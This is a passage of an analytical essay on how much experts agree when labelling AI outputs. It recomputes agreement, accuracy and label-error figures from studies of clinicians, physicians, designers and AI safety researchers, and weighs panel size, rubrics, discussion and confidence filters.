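Adding experts to a panel doesn't resolve differences in their individual standards. If one psychiatrist requires a disclaimer and another doesn't, no average will satisfy both, and a panel of 1,000 would only measure more precisely how many hold each view. When the profession is evenly divided on an item, extra votes won't produce a stable winner either.

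But panels usually only need to find the output that psychiatrists on the whole prefer, and extra votes do help with that. Suppose the ICC is 0.30, excluding differences in strictness, and let R be the reliability of a k-person average from the Spearman–Brown formula. The probability that the average picks the output the whole profession would rate higher is then ½ + arcsin(√R)/π, which is 68% for one psychiatrist, 77% for three and 86% for ten. The three-person panel in the study would get nearly a quarter of such labels wrong, so it was too small even for this easier task, and a larger one would do clearly better.

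This calculation assumes that panel members are a random sample of psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues chose theirs to differ in subspecialty, theoretical orientation and the patients they treat. Such a panel helps show which outlooks exist but provides little evidence of how common each one is. Its members also probably disagree more than three randomly chosen psychiatrists would. But all three trained in the United States, so a worldwide sample might disagree more. The team calls the result an existence proof that needs replication with other panels.

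### Narrower questions about suicide and psychosis

Other researchers have found much higher agreement on equally sensitive material. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, a benchmark of how chatbots handle users at risk of suicide. The judges were six clinicians employed by Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark. Three of them judged each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot clarified the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. The top rating was "best practice" and the lowest was "high potential for harm". Between them came "suboptimal", for flaws unlikely to hurt the user, and a fourth option covered dimensions that didn't apply to the conversation.

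The clinicians were unanimous on 336 of the 450 decisions (74.7%), split 2–1 on 113, and each chose a different rating on the remaining one. Pairs of clinicians therefore agreed 83% of the time, and alpha was 0.77. In 63 of the 229 pairs of ratings that disagreed, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". The scoring rule makes such wide gaps likely, because a single serious fault sets the rating for the whole dimension. If one clinician notices that the chatbot never gave a crisis line and another misses it, their ratings can be at opposite ends of the scale.

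Each panel had one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists, and the psychologist was the outvoted member in only 7 of the 113 splits. If all three had been equally likely to be outvoted, the figure would have been about 38. The counsellors and therapists therefore agreed with the psychologist on about 86% of decisions but with each other on only 76%, and adding their votes changed the psychologist's label on fewer than 2% of decisions. The psychologists may have been more accurate, or they may have applied the rubric in the most typical way, but it is impossible to tell which from the votes alone.

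In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) asked seven yes/no questions about chatbot answers to users with symptoms of psychosis. The questions included whether the answer validates the user's delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. Two people judged 64 answers on all seven questions, with a kappa of 0.80. They settled their disagreements through discussion, and the resulting labels became the study's human-consensus dataset.

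Neither rater had clinical training, although figures like this kappa are often quoted as expert agreement. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the questions, and the team reworded those on which raters agreed poorly in a trial with three practice messages. The kappa therefore shows that two laypeople can apply clinicians' criteria consistently, but not whether clinicians would give the same answers. Reese and colleagues plan to use clinically trained raters in later work.

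### Physicians' verdicts in HealthBench

Yes/no questions don't always produce high agreement. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models answer health questions, includes many physician verdicts on whether an answer meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, given by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, an answer and one of 34 criteria.

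The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Most of these disagreements are 1–1 ties, because 94.1% of cases have exactly two votes. Pairs of physicians agreed about 78% of the time, only five percentage points below the VERA-MH clinicians. But the physicians found the criterion met in 77% of their verdicts, so random votes in that proportion would agree 65% of the time, and kappa is about 0.38. The VERA-MH clinicians spread their ratings over four categories, with chance agreement of only about 28%. This difference in chance agreement accounts for much of the gap between the VERA-MH clinicians' 0.77 and the physicians' 0.38.

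Borgohain and Mariathas also quote a range of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians from the original HealthBench paper. This probably refers to macro-F1, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians and gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the "met" ones. It can hardly be plain agreement, because physicians split only 30% of the time even in the most disputed of seven groups of cases.

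Differences in strictness among the physicians hardly mattered. The identity of the physician casting a vote explained 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. On the psychiatrists' boundaries scale, strictness probably accounts for more than half of the variance. A yes/no criterion leaves less room for personal standards than a five-point scale, and an unusual rater has less influence among 186 physicians than among three psychiatrists.

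The criterion explained another 15.8% of the variance. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to case-specific disagreement, but this is too high because their model has no term for the answer being judged, so the remainder also includes real differences in answer quality. For yes/no votes, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of raters disagree, or 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement that isn't explained by some raters being stricter than others therefore makes up about 59% of the variance, and real differences between answers make up about 23%.

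Missing information was one of the few things that predicted disagreement. HealthBench's physicians had separately tagged some prompts as lacking context or being ambiguously worded. The graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases on those prompts, compared with 13.2% on prompts with no uncertainty. Surprisingly, they disagreed no more than usual (13.4%) on prompts where medicine has no settled answer. This pattern fits rater B's comment to Jafari and colleagues that psychiatrists judging isolated answers each have to imagine the patient, and may imagine different ones. But the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better prompts would remove only part of it.

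Newer medical papers address two of these weaknesses. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged every criterion on 159 answers. The team compared each physician's judgments with those of the other two, and a fourth physician decided where those two disagreed. This procedure resolves every dispute and measures how consistent each physician is with colleagues. *Position* (2026), a paper on treatment outcomes in medical AI, checked the criteria themselves. Official guidelines supported 881 (89%) of the 985 clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench, and contradicted 28. Physicians could agree perfectly on whether an answer meets one of those 28 criteria and still reward bad advice.

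### Professionals comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to collecting the overall choices that preference labels require. It is OpenAI's test of models on real work from 44 occupations, from nursing to mechanical engineering. Graders from the relevant occupation saw a task and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For the main results, three graders judged each model output.

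GDPval's graders agreed 70.8% of the time, counting half a point when one called a tie and the other chose a winner. Differences in strictness can't explain the disagreement, because each grader compared the outputs directly. The figure is close to the agreement among labellers (72%) and among researchers (73%) in OpenAI's early summarisation work, even though GDPval's graders were specialists who spent far longer on each decision.

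Agreement was higher for weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to outputs that are easier to tell from human work, but chance also contributes. Suppose graders prefer the human's work 85% of the time, prefer the model's 10% of the time, and call a tie otherwise. Random votes in those proportions would produce 78% agreement under the half-point rule, compared with about 50% for a model that wins as often as it loses. Average agreement across strong and weak models is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the close comparisons are. Patwardhan and colleagues considered the usual chance-corrected coefficients a poor fit for ordered scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, but Krippendorff's alpha can be used with such scores.

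*MKA* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on professional tasks, applied the same agreement measure to pass/fail criteria and found 99.8% agreement. Its criteria are objective checks, such as whether a computed value lies within a tolerance or a required field is present. By contrast, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had expert graders write their own rubrics before scoring answers, and only 46.7% of the score pairs from different graders were within ten percentage points of each other. When the graders then reviewed an automatically generated rubric and a language model's scores based on it, they found the rubric at least mainly acceptable in every case and the scores in 96% of cases. Experts who would have given quite different scores can thus all approve the same one, which is a reason for caution about datasets in which experts only confirm an existing label.

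### Format, rubric or choice of cases

| Study | Votes per item | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Score from 1 to 5 | ICC 0.09–0.30 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 3 clinicians | Four categories with detailed rules | 83%, alpha 0.77 |
| Reese and colleagues | 2 laypeople | Seven yes/no questions | Kappa 0.80 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Mostly 2 physicians | Criterion met or not | 78%, kappa about 0.38 |
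| Patwardhan and colleagues | 3 professionals | Which work is better | 71%, ties count half |
| *MKA* | 3 professionals | Pass or fail on facts | 99.8% |

The answer format explains part of the pattern, since a scale lets raters differ in strictness, which a yes/no question mostly prevents. It can't be the main cause, because HealthBench's physicians also gave yes/no verdicts and agreed only moderately beyond chance. The coefficients for VERA-MH and the psychosis questions may also be slightly too high. Both studies pool questions with very different typical answers, so raters who know only the typical answer to each question will agree more often than the pooled chance rate assumes.

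The choice of cases explains little of the difference in agreement between VERA-MH's clinicians and the three psychiatrists, because VERA-MH is entirely about suicide risk, one of the topics on which the psychiatrists differed most. But the clinicians read conversations of up to 20 turns, while the psychiatrists saw one message and one answer. The added context probably helped the clinicians agree, since missing context is associated with more disagreement in HealthBench.

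The rubric seems to matter most. In the psychosis study, the majority vote of three AI judges matched the human consensus with a kappa of 0.97 on whether an answer fails to refer the user to professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellishes a delusion. The answers and judges were the same for both questions. VERA-MH has a written rule for the point that divided raters A and C, and counts a chatbot that never reminds the user that it is an AI as "suboptimal". In the psychiatrists' rubric, a 4 on boundaries required a clear role statement and a referral where needed, while a 2 meant no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis. An answer that refers the user to a professional, makes no diagnosis and has no disclaimer fits neither description. A clearer rule would almost certainly have brought the scores closer together, although Jafari and colleagues don't expect further calibration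 to do so.

They can fairly reply, though, that Rater A could follow a rule that requires a disclaimer and still think the disclaimer unnecessary. The clinicians would then agree because whoever wrote the rubric had decided the question. Bentley and colleagues also trained their raters, gave them feedback after every 30 conversations and drew them all from one employer, which they acknowledge may have raised agreement. No study in the table varied the format, the rubric or the cases while keeping the rest fixed, so we can only guess at the size of each effect.

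Narrow criteria also do not determine which output is better overall. Three physicians might all confirm that output A tells the patient to call the prescriber about the cough and that output B explains the drug class better. They can still split 2–1 on which answer is better if they weigh those points differently.

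## The vote counts of five designers judging generated images

Few expert projects publish how often their panels were unanimous and how often one vote decided the label. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) published both figures for professional graphic designers who compared AI-generated posters, logos and flyers. Their dataset is called *TASTE*, but so is Baig and colleagues' unrelated test of AI safety proposals, so we call it "the designer dataset".

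### Ten designers and nine criteria

The ten designers had 4 to 10 years of experience and came from Contra, a network of freelance creative professionals. They worked in two cohorts of five. Both cohorts saw images from the same four models (Seedream 5.0 Lite, GPT Image 1.5, FLUX.2 max and Nano Banana 2) without knowing which model made each image. The first cohort mainly judged style, and the second judged how well an image followed a written description. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts, with four images per prompt. Four images form six pairs, so there are 480 pairs per criterion and 4,320 in total, each with five votes.

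| Vote | Designers | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 6.25% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 31.25% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 62.5% |

Nearly half of the majority labels would flip if one designer changed sides.

These votes come from rankings of the four images generated for each prompt. Designers chose between two images at a time, with no ties allowed, and Zhu and colleagues turned each designer's choices into a ranking. They report that no designer's choices were ever circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is surprising for 3,600 rankings of often similar images, since random choices in all six comparisons would produce a circle 62.5% of the time. However, designers continued until their ranking was "settled", so the software may have inferred some choices without showing the designer those pairs. The data therefore can't be used to measure how often designers contradict themselves,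 and a designer's six votes on a prompt are not six independent pieces of evidence.

### Three tests against random voting

Before training a model on the votes, Zhu and colleagues tested whether they differed from random rankings.

The first test uses Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. For two designers who rank the same four images, tau is the number of image pairs they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total of six pairs. Tau therefore equals 2a − 1, where a is the share of image pairs on which they agree. Tau averages 0.152 across the nine criteria, which means 57.6% agreement. The vote counts give the same figure. Of the ten pairs of designers, all agree in a 5–0 vote, six in a 4–1 vote and four in a 3–2 vote. These splits make up 17.3%, 36.1% and 46.6% of votes, so a = 0.173 + 0.6 × 0.361 + 0.4 × 0.466 = 0.576.

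The second test uses the majority share, the fraction of the panel that voted for the winner, which averages 0.741. Random votes also produce majorities, with an average share of 0.6875 (1 × 0.0625 + 0.8 × 0.3125 + 0.6 × 0.625). The paper's table of reference values instead gives 0.625, which is the proportion of random votes that split 3–2. The appendix has the correct distribution, so the mistake doesn't affect the test, but it makes the designers' average look 12 points above chance when it is 5 points above.

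The third test counts voting cycles. Suppose three designers rank three images A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the panel has no best image even though each designer does. If five designers ranked four images at random, a cycle would occur on 21.1% of prompts.

| Cohort | Criterion | Pairwise agreement | Prompts with a cycle (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Overall preference | 58% | 12 |
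| Style | Mood and tone | 57% | 10 |
| Style | Visual hierarchy | 56% | 7 |
| Style | Colour harmony | 55% | 11 |
| Style | Typographic craft | 56% | 6 |
| Description | Overall preference | 58% | 12 |
| Description | Colour accuracy | 57% | 9 |
| Description | Spatial accuracy | 59% | 12 |
| Description | Correct text | 61% | 5 |

The designers' votes on every criterion differ from random voting beyond reasonable doubt. But even weak agreement is easy to detect across 480 pairs, so this result is little evidence that a particular label is right.

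Designers agreed most on whether the requested text appeared correctly and least on colour harmony. Each agreement rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the gap between these two criteria is probably real, but the order of the criteria between them is uncertain. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, found a similar pattern among other professionals from the same network, who agreed more on whether an output followed the prompt than on its visual appeal. Agreement also depended on output quality. For landing pages, Kendall's W, a measure of agreement across a panel, fell from 0.484 for first ideas to 0.333 for finished designs. By the later stage, all the models produced usable pages, and evaluators increasingly explained their choices by personal taste. Random rankings by five people average a W of 0.2, so 0.333 is not far above chance.

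Zhu and colleagues also drew samples of the same shape from other ranking data. Pairwise agreement was 57% for types of sushi, about the same as among the designers. It was 61% for films and 65% for images from the four strongest models in an older dataset of mostly photographic pictures.

### What voting cycles reveal about camps

Low agreement can mean that all the designers share a weak preference and often deviate from it, or that the panel contains groups with opposite tastes. A soft label or a larger panel helps in the first case. In the second, the majority label mostly reflects which group had more members on the panel.

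Zhu and colleagues argue that cycles can distinguish a shared leaning from camps. If everyone leans towards the same order, majorities will usually follow it, and cycles will be rarer than under random rankings. Zhu and colleagues expect camps to make cycles more common. The designers' majorities formed cycles on 84 of 720 prompts, compared with about 152 for random rankings, and no criterion exceeded the random rate. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this rules out camps.

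The low rate fits a weak shared order, but it doesn't rule out camps. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved that with three options and a very large group, random rankings produce more cycles than any other distribution of preferences, except those whose own majority preferences already form a cycle. Small panels can behave differently, but two camps with opposite rankings never produce a cycle on a panel of any odd size. If some designers on a panel of five rank the images A-B-C-D and the rest rank them D-C-B-A, one side has at least three votes, so its order is the majority order. Cycles become more common only under special arrangements, such as three camps whose orders rotate as in the earlier example. The sushi rankings had a cycle in only 10.7% of samples, which doesn't show that everyone has the same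 taste in sushi.

The vote counts are better evidence, because two completely opposed camps of three and two would split 3–2 on every pair of images, and the designers were unanimous on 17.3%. If there were milder camps, some designers would agree with each other more than with the rest, but Zhu and colleagues found a single dissenter in each cohort instead. One designer in the style cohort was among the two who disagreed most on each of the five criteria, and one in the description cohort was among the two who disagreed most on three of four. With only five people per cohort, nobody can tell whether such a designer is careless or represents a substantial minority of the profession.

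### How many labels are wrong

The paper doesn't estimate how many majority labels are wrong, but the vote counts allow a rough calculation. It assumes that one image in each pair is better, that all pairs are equally hard, and that the designers are equally accurate and err independently. The formula that converts agreement to accuracy then gives each designer an accuracy of q = (1 + √0.152)/2, or about 0.70. The majority of five such designers would be right 83% of the time.

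The assumption that all pairs are equally difficult fits the votes imperfectly, predicting too many 4–1 votes and too few 5–0 and 3–2 votes. Two other assumptions fit better. Difficulty might vary smoothly, from pairs that divide the profession evenly to pairs on which nearly all designers agree (a beta distribution with both parameters at 2.8). Or 47% of pairs might have a clear winner that each designer picks 79% of the time, while on the rest each designer is equally likely to pick either image.

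| Assumption | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 | One designer right | Majority right | Second panel picks same winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal difficulty | 16.5% | 38.6% | 44.9% | 70% | 83% | 72% |
| Smooth variation | 17.4% | 35.8% | 46.8% | 66% | 76% | 67% |
| Clear pairs and coin tosses | 17.3% | 36.1% | 46.6% | 63% | 70% | 67% |
| Actual votes | 17.3% | 36.1% | 46.6% | | | |

These cases are hard to tell apart with only five votes per item, although the error rate of the labels ranges from 17% to 30% across them. The last column is more certain, because under both assumptions that fit well, a new panel of five similar designers would choose the other image on about a third of pairs. Errors that the designers share, such as a preference for glossy images, would make the labels less accurate but not less stable.

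### Twenty designers on the same screens

A larger panel can show how much difficulty varies. For *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) recruited 20 designers, who each judged the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two designers agreed 62.4% of the time on average, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25. This agreement rate is somewhat higher than the 58% for overall preference in the designer dataset, although the DesignPref designers spent only about nine seconds per pair. The images and models differed too much for a direct comparison.

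The panel split 11–9 or 10–10 on 106 of the 600 pairs (17.7%). Pairs on which each vote is a coin flip would split this closely about half the time, so at most about 36% of the 600 pairs can be of that kind. A model in which difficulty varies smoothly across pairs, fitted only to the agreement rate, predicts 17.8% close splits. If design preferences vary in the same way in the designer dataset, the middle estimate is the most plausible, and about one in four of that dataset's majority labels is wrong, meaning that most designers would prefer the other image.

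Peng and colleagues state that 28.5% of comparisons have a pairwise disagreement rate of 96% or more. A literal rate that high is impossible with 20 designers, because 47% of pairs still agree even when the vote splits 10–10. The 96% almost certainly means 96% of the maximum possible disagreement, which corresponds to a split of 12–8 or closer.

Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on the 106 closest pairs. Some wanted a calm screen with few options, while others wanted more information in one view. They also disagreed about light and dark themes, decorative pictures and how many controls to show. These look like differences in taste rather than mistakes, but the designers saw their earlier choices before writing their explanations, so some may have come up with reasons for choices that had been nearly arbitrary.

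Strength ratings were even less consistent than choices. One designer called the winner "much better" on 0.2% of pairs and another on 94%. A rule that gives more weight to strong preferences would therefore mostly favor the designers who choose "much better" most often.

### What one designer would score

Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on the designers' votes, and it picked the majority winner on 61.1% of the validation pairs. They compare this with a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1%, which they describe as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. By that standard, the model is 13 points less accurate than a single designer.

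But their formula divides the winner's votes by five, so each designer's own vote counts toward the majority that the designer is supposed to predict. In a 3–2 vote, three of the five designers are counted as correct, for an average score of 0.6. Yet the other four designers are tied 2–2 for each of those three, and they voted 3–1 against each of the two dissenters. With half credit for ties, the average score should be 0.3.

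| Vote | Published formula | Designer's own vote left out |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average over the dataset | 0.741 | 0.602 |
| Average for coin flips | 0.6875 | 0.500 |

The last column is not in the paper and was recalculated from the published vote counts. The model's task was slightly different, since its score measures agreement with the majority of all five designers. The same counts imply that a sixth designer from the same pool would match that majority 61% to 62% of the time, so the model is close to a designer's level.

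But the model had some advantages over a sixth designer. It learned from votes by the same five people, and its 61.1% is the best of several configurations compared on the same validation data. It also doesn't behave much like a designer. If difficulty varies smoothly across comparisons, a sixth designer should match about 74% of 5–0 votes, 64% of 4–1 votes and 55% of 3–2 votes. The model matched 65%, 60% and 60%, so it did worse than expected on the easy comparisons and better than expected on the close ones.

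The 74.1% limit applies to a different task, predicting individual designers' votes with one answer per pair. Brain-imaging researchers face the same problem when they test how well a model predicts individual subjects' data. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calculates the limit twice, once with each subject included in the group average and once with the subject left out. The first figure is too high because the average is fitted to the same data it is tested on, and the second is too low because the average is based on less data. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* uses the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

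In DesignPref, a model trained on one designer's 360 labels correctly predicted that designer's other choices 60.2% of the time on average, while a model trained on everyone's labels, 20 times as many, did so 57.5% of the time. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence for personalised models and against pooling votes. But given how much the designers disagreed, someone who knew the majority's view of every pair would predict individual choices correctly about 71% of the time. The pooled model fell far below that, so it had not learned the majority view well enough to show the limits of majority labels. The 2.7-point gap between the models is also uncertain because the test covered only 120 different pairs.

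### How wrong labels lower a judge's score

Suppose an AI judge picks the better image with probability t, and the majority label is right with probability L. If their errors are independent, the judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = tL + (1 − t)(1 − L).

This rearranges to

measured accuracy − ½ = (2L − 1)(t − ½).

Wrong labels thus pull every judge's score towards 50%. If 76% of labels are right, 2L − 1 is 0.52, and a judge that is right 80% of the time scores 66%. The gap between two judges' scores shrinks by about half, so a benchmark needs roughly four times as many items to detect it.

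L is the score a perfect judge would get. Zhu and colleagues propose a limit of 76.7%, which assumes that a perfect judge would match every 5–0 and 4–1 label and half of the 3–2 labels. They warn that a score above 78% probably means that validation data leaked into training. But if difficulty were equal, a judge trained without leaked data could reach 83%. The warning is reasonable if difficulty varies, but the votes alone don't guarantee that the warning is correct.

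The formula underestimates measured accuracy when a judge and the panel find the same pairs hard. If difficulty varies smoothly across pairs, one designer is right 66% of the time. The formula predicts a measured accuracy of 58% for that designer, but the actual figure is 61%, because the designer and the panel both do well on the clear pairs. Correcting a judge's score with a single error rate can therefore make the judge look more accurate than it is.

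Label noise alone doesn't explain the low scores of existing AI judges. The nine that Zhu and colleagues tested without training them on the dataset scored between 49.9% and 54.3%, while a sixth designer would have scored above 61% on the same labels. For the language models among these judges, much of the problem was position bias. On 77.5% of pairs, Qwen3-VL-4B chose the same position after the two images were swapped, which earned half credit. It matched the majority on 63% of the remaining pairs, so its overall score was 53%.

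A fairer way to compare a model with a designer is to have the model replace one member of the panel. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test that uses a modest number of human labels to determine whether a model can replace human annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to projects in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a panel of human votes, replaces one vote with the model's and checks whether agreement falls by more than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough. Because the test measures agreement, a model that shares the designers' bias toward glossy images would pass more easily than one that doesn't.

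## Experiments with discussion, confidence and agreement filters

A project can try to get better labels without hiring more experts by letting the panel talk and vote again, asking each expert how sure they are, or dropping the items on which the votes conflict. All three tend to raise the published agreement rate, but a higher rate doesn't prove that the labels are better. People tend to agree after talking to each other, and dropping the disputed items removes most of the disagreement from the dataset.

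### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues tested discussion and confidence together when they built *TASTE*. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 prompts. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence on each prompt as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and scored everything again.

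To calculate the agreement rate, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences only with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the conversation. The number of usable comparisons is in brackets.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
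| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

With discussion alone, overall agreement fell from 53% to 49%. The headline gain, from 53% to 68%, came from combining discussion with the confidence filter. The filter accounts for the first six points and discussion for the other nine, but the standard error on those nine is more than eight points, so they could easily be chance.

The table also allows a different reading. Before discussion, strong-confidence judgements agreed with outsiders 59% of the time and all the others 52%. Afterwards the figures were 68% and 44%. Talking may have done little for the scores and a good deal for the researchers' sense of which scores to trust. That would make discussion useful to a project that can afford to throw away four-fifths of its judgements, and nearly useless to one that has to label every item. (The 44% is probably not a real tendency to disagree. When Baig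 and colleagues compared proposals written for different prompts, weak and medium confidence gave 49% and 51%.)

One researcher, R1, supplied 30 of the 58 strong-confidence comparisons made after discussion. R1's agreement with outsiders rose only slightly, from 59% before any filtering to 62%. The other six researchers who reported strong confidence had between two and eight comparisons each, and together they reached 75% agreement. Agreement rose for all seven, which is some evidence that the improvement is real, but most of it comes from the other six researchers' 28 comparisons.

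### What talking can settle

Misreadings caused 17% of the recorded disagreements, unfamiliarity with earlier work 9%, and text that confused both researchers 6%. Discussion can resolve all of these, which make up about a third of the total. Different expectations (23%) and different weightings of a proposal's merits (21%) are harder to resolve this way. In 5% of cases the researchers differed over how well a proposal answered its prompt, and the remaining 19% had other causes.

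These percentages depend on how Claude Fable 5, an AI model, summarised the disagreements, drew up the categories and sorted the cases into them. The transcripts also can't contain a mistake that both partners made, because neither would have brought it up.

Baig and colleagues also checked whether discussion does more than average the two partners' scores. They took the strong-confidence preferences from before the discussion, averaged each score with the partner's, and kept the pairs of proposals that were still at least a point apart. Agreement with outsiders was 57% on 44 comparisons, no better than the 59% without averaging. They conclude that discussion adds information that the separate scores don't contain.

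This is plausible, but the test was very unlikely to show anything else. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two people who agree 59% of the time would agree about 61% of the time once one of them is replaced by an average of two equally good raters. A sample of 44 comparisons is too small to detect a two-point gain. If the partner reported weak confidence, the expected gain would be even smaller. The two methods also started from different judgements. After a discussion, a researcher whose partner had raised a good objection could lower their confidence and so drop out of the comparison, while the averaging test used the confidence reported before the discussion.

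### Ten minutes per proposal

Some readers of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had too little time to form a considered opinion. The schedule allowed 90 minutes of solo work and 60 minutes of discussion for every five prompts (fifteen proposals), or six minutes of solo work and four minutes of discussion per proposal. The professionals in *GDPval* took over an hour per comparison.

In a separate collection, Baig and colleagues used proposals of about 500 words, nearly twice the usual length, with no discussion or confidence ratings. Agreement was around 50%. They concluded that the reviewers would have needed more time as well as a discussion stage.

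The objection also applies to the main result, because researchers who discussed a proposal spent more time on it, and no comparison group spent the same four minutes rereading alone. Some of the benefit could come from the second look. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read pairs of AI responses before choosing one, found that rereading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other. Going back and forth between the two responses at least twice was more common among those who disagreed, probably because they were undecided. But annotators chose how to read, so this doesn't show that making people reread would raise agreement. More time also wouldn't help two researchers agree if they differ only in how they weigh novelty.

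### Older methods of structured discussion

Researchers in other fields have studied how to combine expert opinions since the 1950s. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually without meeting. In 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their estimates drew much closer together over five rounds, but nobody could check whether they had also become more accurate.

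In 2018, Joaquín Navajas and colleagues asked a live crowd of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions with checkable answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. This is strong evidence that small, separate discussions can help where a right answer exists and some people know more than others. It is weaker evidence that they help people judge between research proposals, where much of the disagreement concerns forecasts and priorities.

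Baig and colleagues compare their procedure to the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Victoria Hemming and colleagues set out in a 2018 practical guide. In IDEA, experts make private estimates, discuss their differences and make a second private estimate, and a coordinator then combines the second estimates. *TASTE* does not combine the revised scores. Each of its labels is one researcher's revised opinion, and the paper tests averaging only on the scores from before the discussion. Combining all four researchers' revised scores might have produced better labels, but nobody would have been left to check them. A project with four raters per prompt has to choose between using them all to improve the label and keeping some back to better estimate its quality.

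In a discussion, one confident person can also win the argument without being right. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large language models, recommends an expert labelling workflow that tries to limit this risk. Experts label independently before they talk, and after the main round they discuss only selected disagreements. If two experts still disagree, a neutral expert decides, so that the label doesn't go to "whoever argues longer".

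Projects often measure the effect of discussion by agreement among the people who took part, which almost guarantees an improvement. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after the annotators talked. In *TASTE*, which measured agreement with outsiders, it fell from 53% to 49%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but an outside check would be useful in both. In *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group conversations about chess puzzles, twelve trainee annotators matched a set of reference labels 65.4% of the time. After they saw the reference labels and revised their answers, they matched them 92.3% of the time. The paper warns against reading the second figure as independent agreement, since it measures how readily the trainees responded to the reference.

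### From scores to 92 labels

Annotators' confidence can identify the more reliable judgements without any discussion. In Chang and colleagues' panels of engineers and computer scientists, all three annotators said they were certain on 41 of 150 pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.545 on those pairs and 0.270 on the other 109. If the labels were balanced, these values correspond to pairwise agreement of about 77% and 64%. Keeping only the pairs on which all three were certain would have discarded nearly three-quarters of them.

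Baig and colleagues used an even stricter filter, keeping a preference only if one researcher held it with strong confidence after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Among proposals for the same prompt, requiring the score gap raised agreement with outsiders from 68% to 83%. But it left only 19 pairs, of which 18 could be checked. Outsiders agreed on 15 of those 18, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 96%.

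Nineteen pairs are too few for a benchmark, so the team also compared proposals written for different prompts, as long as the same researcher had scored both. This brought the total to 166 pairs, but four proposals appeared 21, 21, 36 and 40 times, because a researcher who gives one proposal an unusually high or low score creates a two-point gap with many others. The team then capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs and 50 proposals.

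When the two proposals came from different prompts, few researchers outside the original pair had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore simulated an outside opinion by drawing one score for each proposal from the researchers in the opposing pairs, so the two scores often came from different people. These simulated opinions matched 77% of the labels across 85 pairs, excluding seven that produced only ties.

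The agreement estimate is sensitive to which pairs are deleted to meet the cap. The team used a fixed deletion rule that didn't depend on agreement. When they deleted pairs at random instead, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%, with a median of 77%. Even after the cap, 40 of the 92 pairs contain one of the four frequent proposals. Without those 40, agreement is about 70%, which implies that it is close to 90% on the pairs with a frequent proposal. If most researchers happen to agree that one proposal is poor, ten labels involving it look reliable for that single reason.

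The labels also come mostly from two of the ten researchers. R1 supplied 38 of the 92 and R3 supplied 27, which together make up 71% of the benchmark. Four researchers supplied none.

### What a perfect judge would score

An agreement rate of 77% is not the highest score that a judge could reach on *TASTE*. Outsiders can disagree with a label because the label is wrong or because they are. If both sides are equally accurate and err independently, the formula that links agreement to accuracy gives

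q = (1 + √(2 × 0.77 − 1)) / 2 = (1 + √0.54) / 2 ≈ 0.87.

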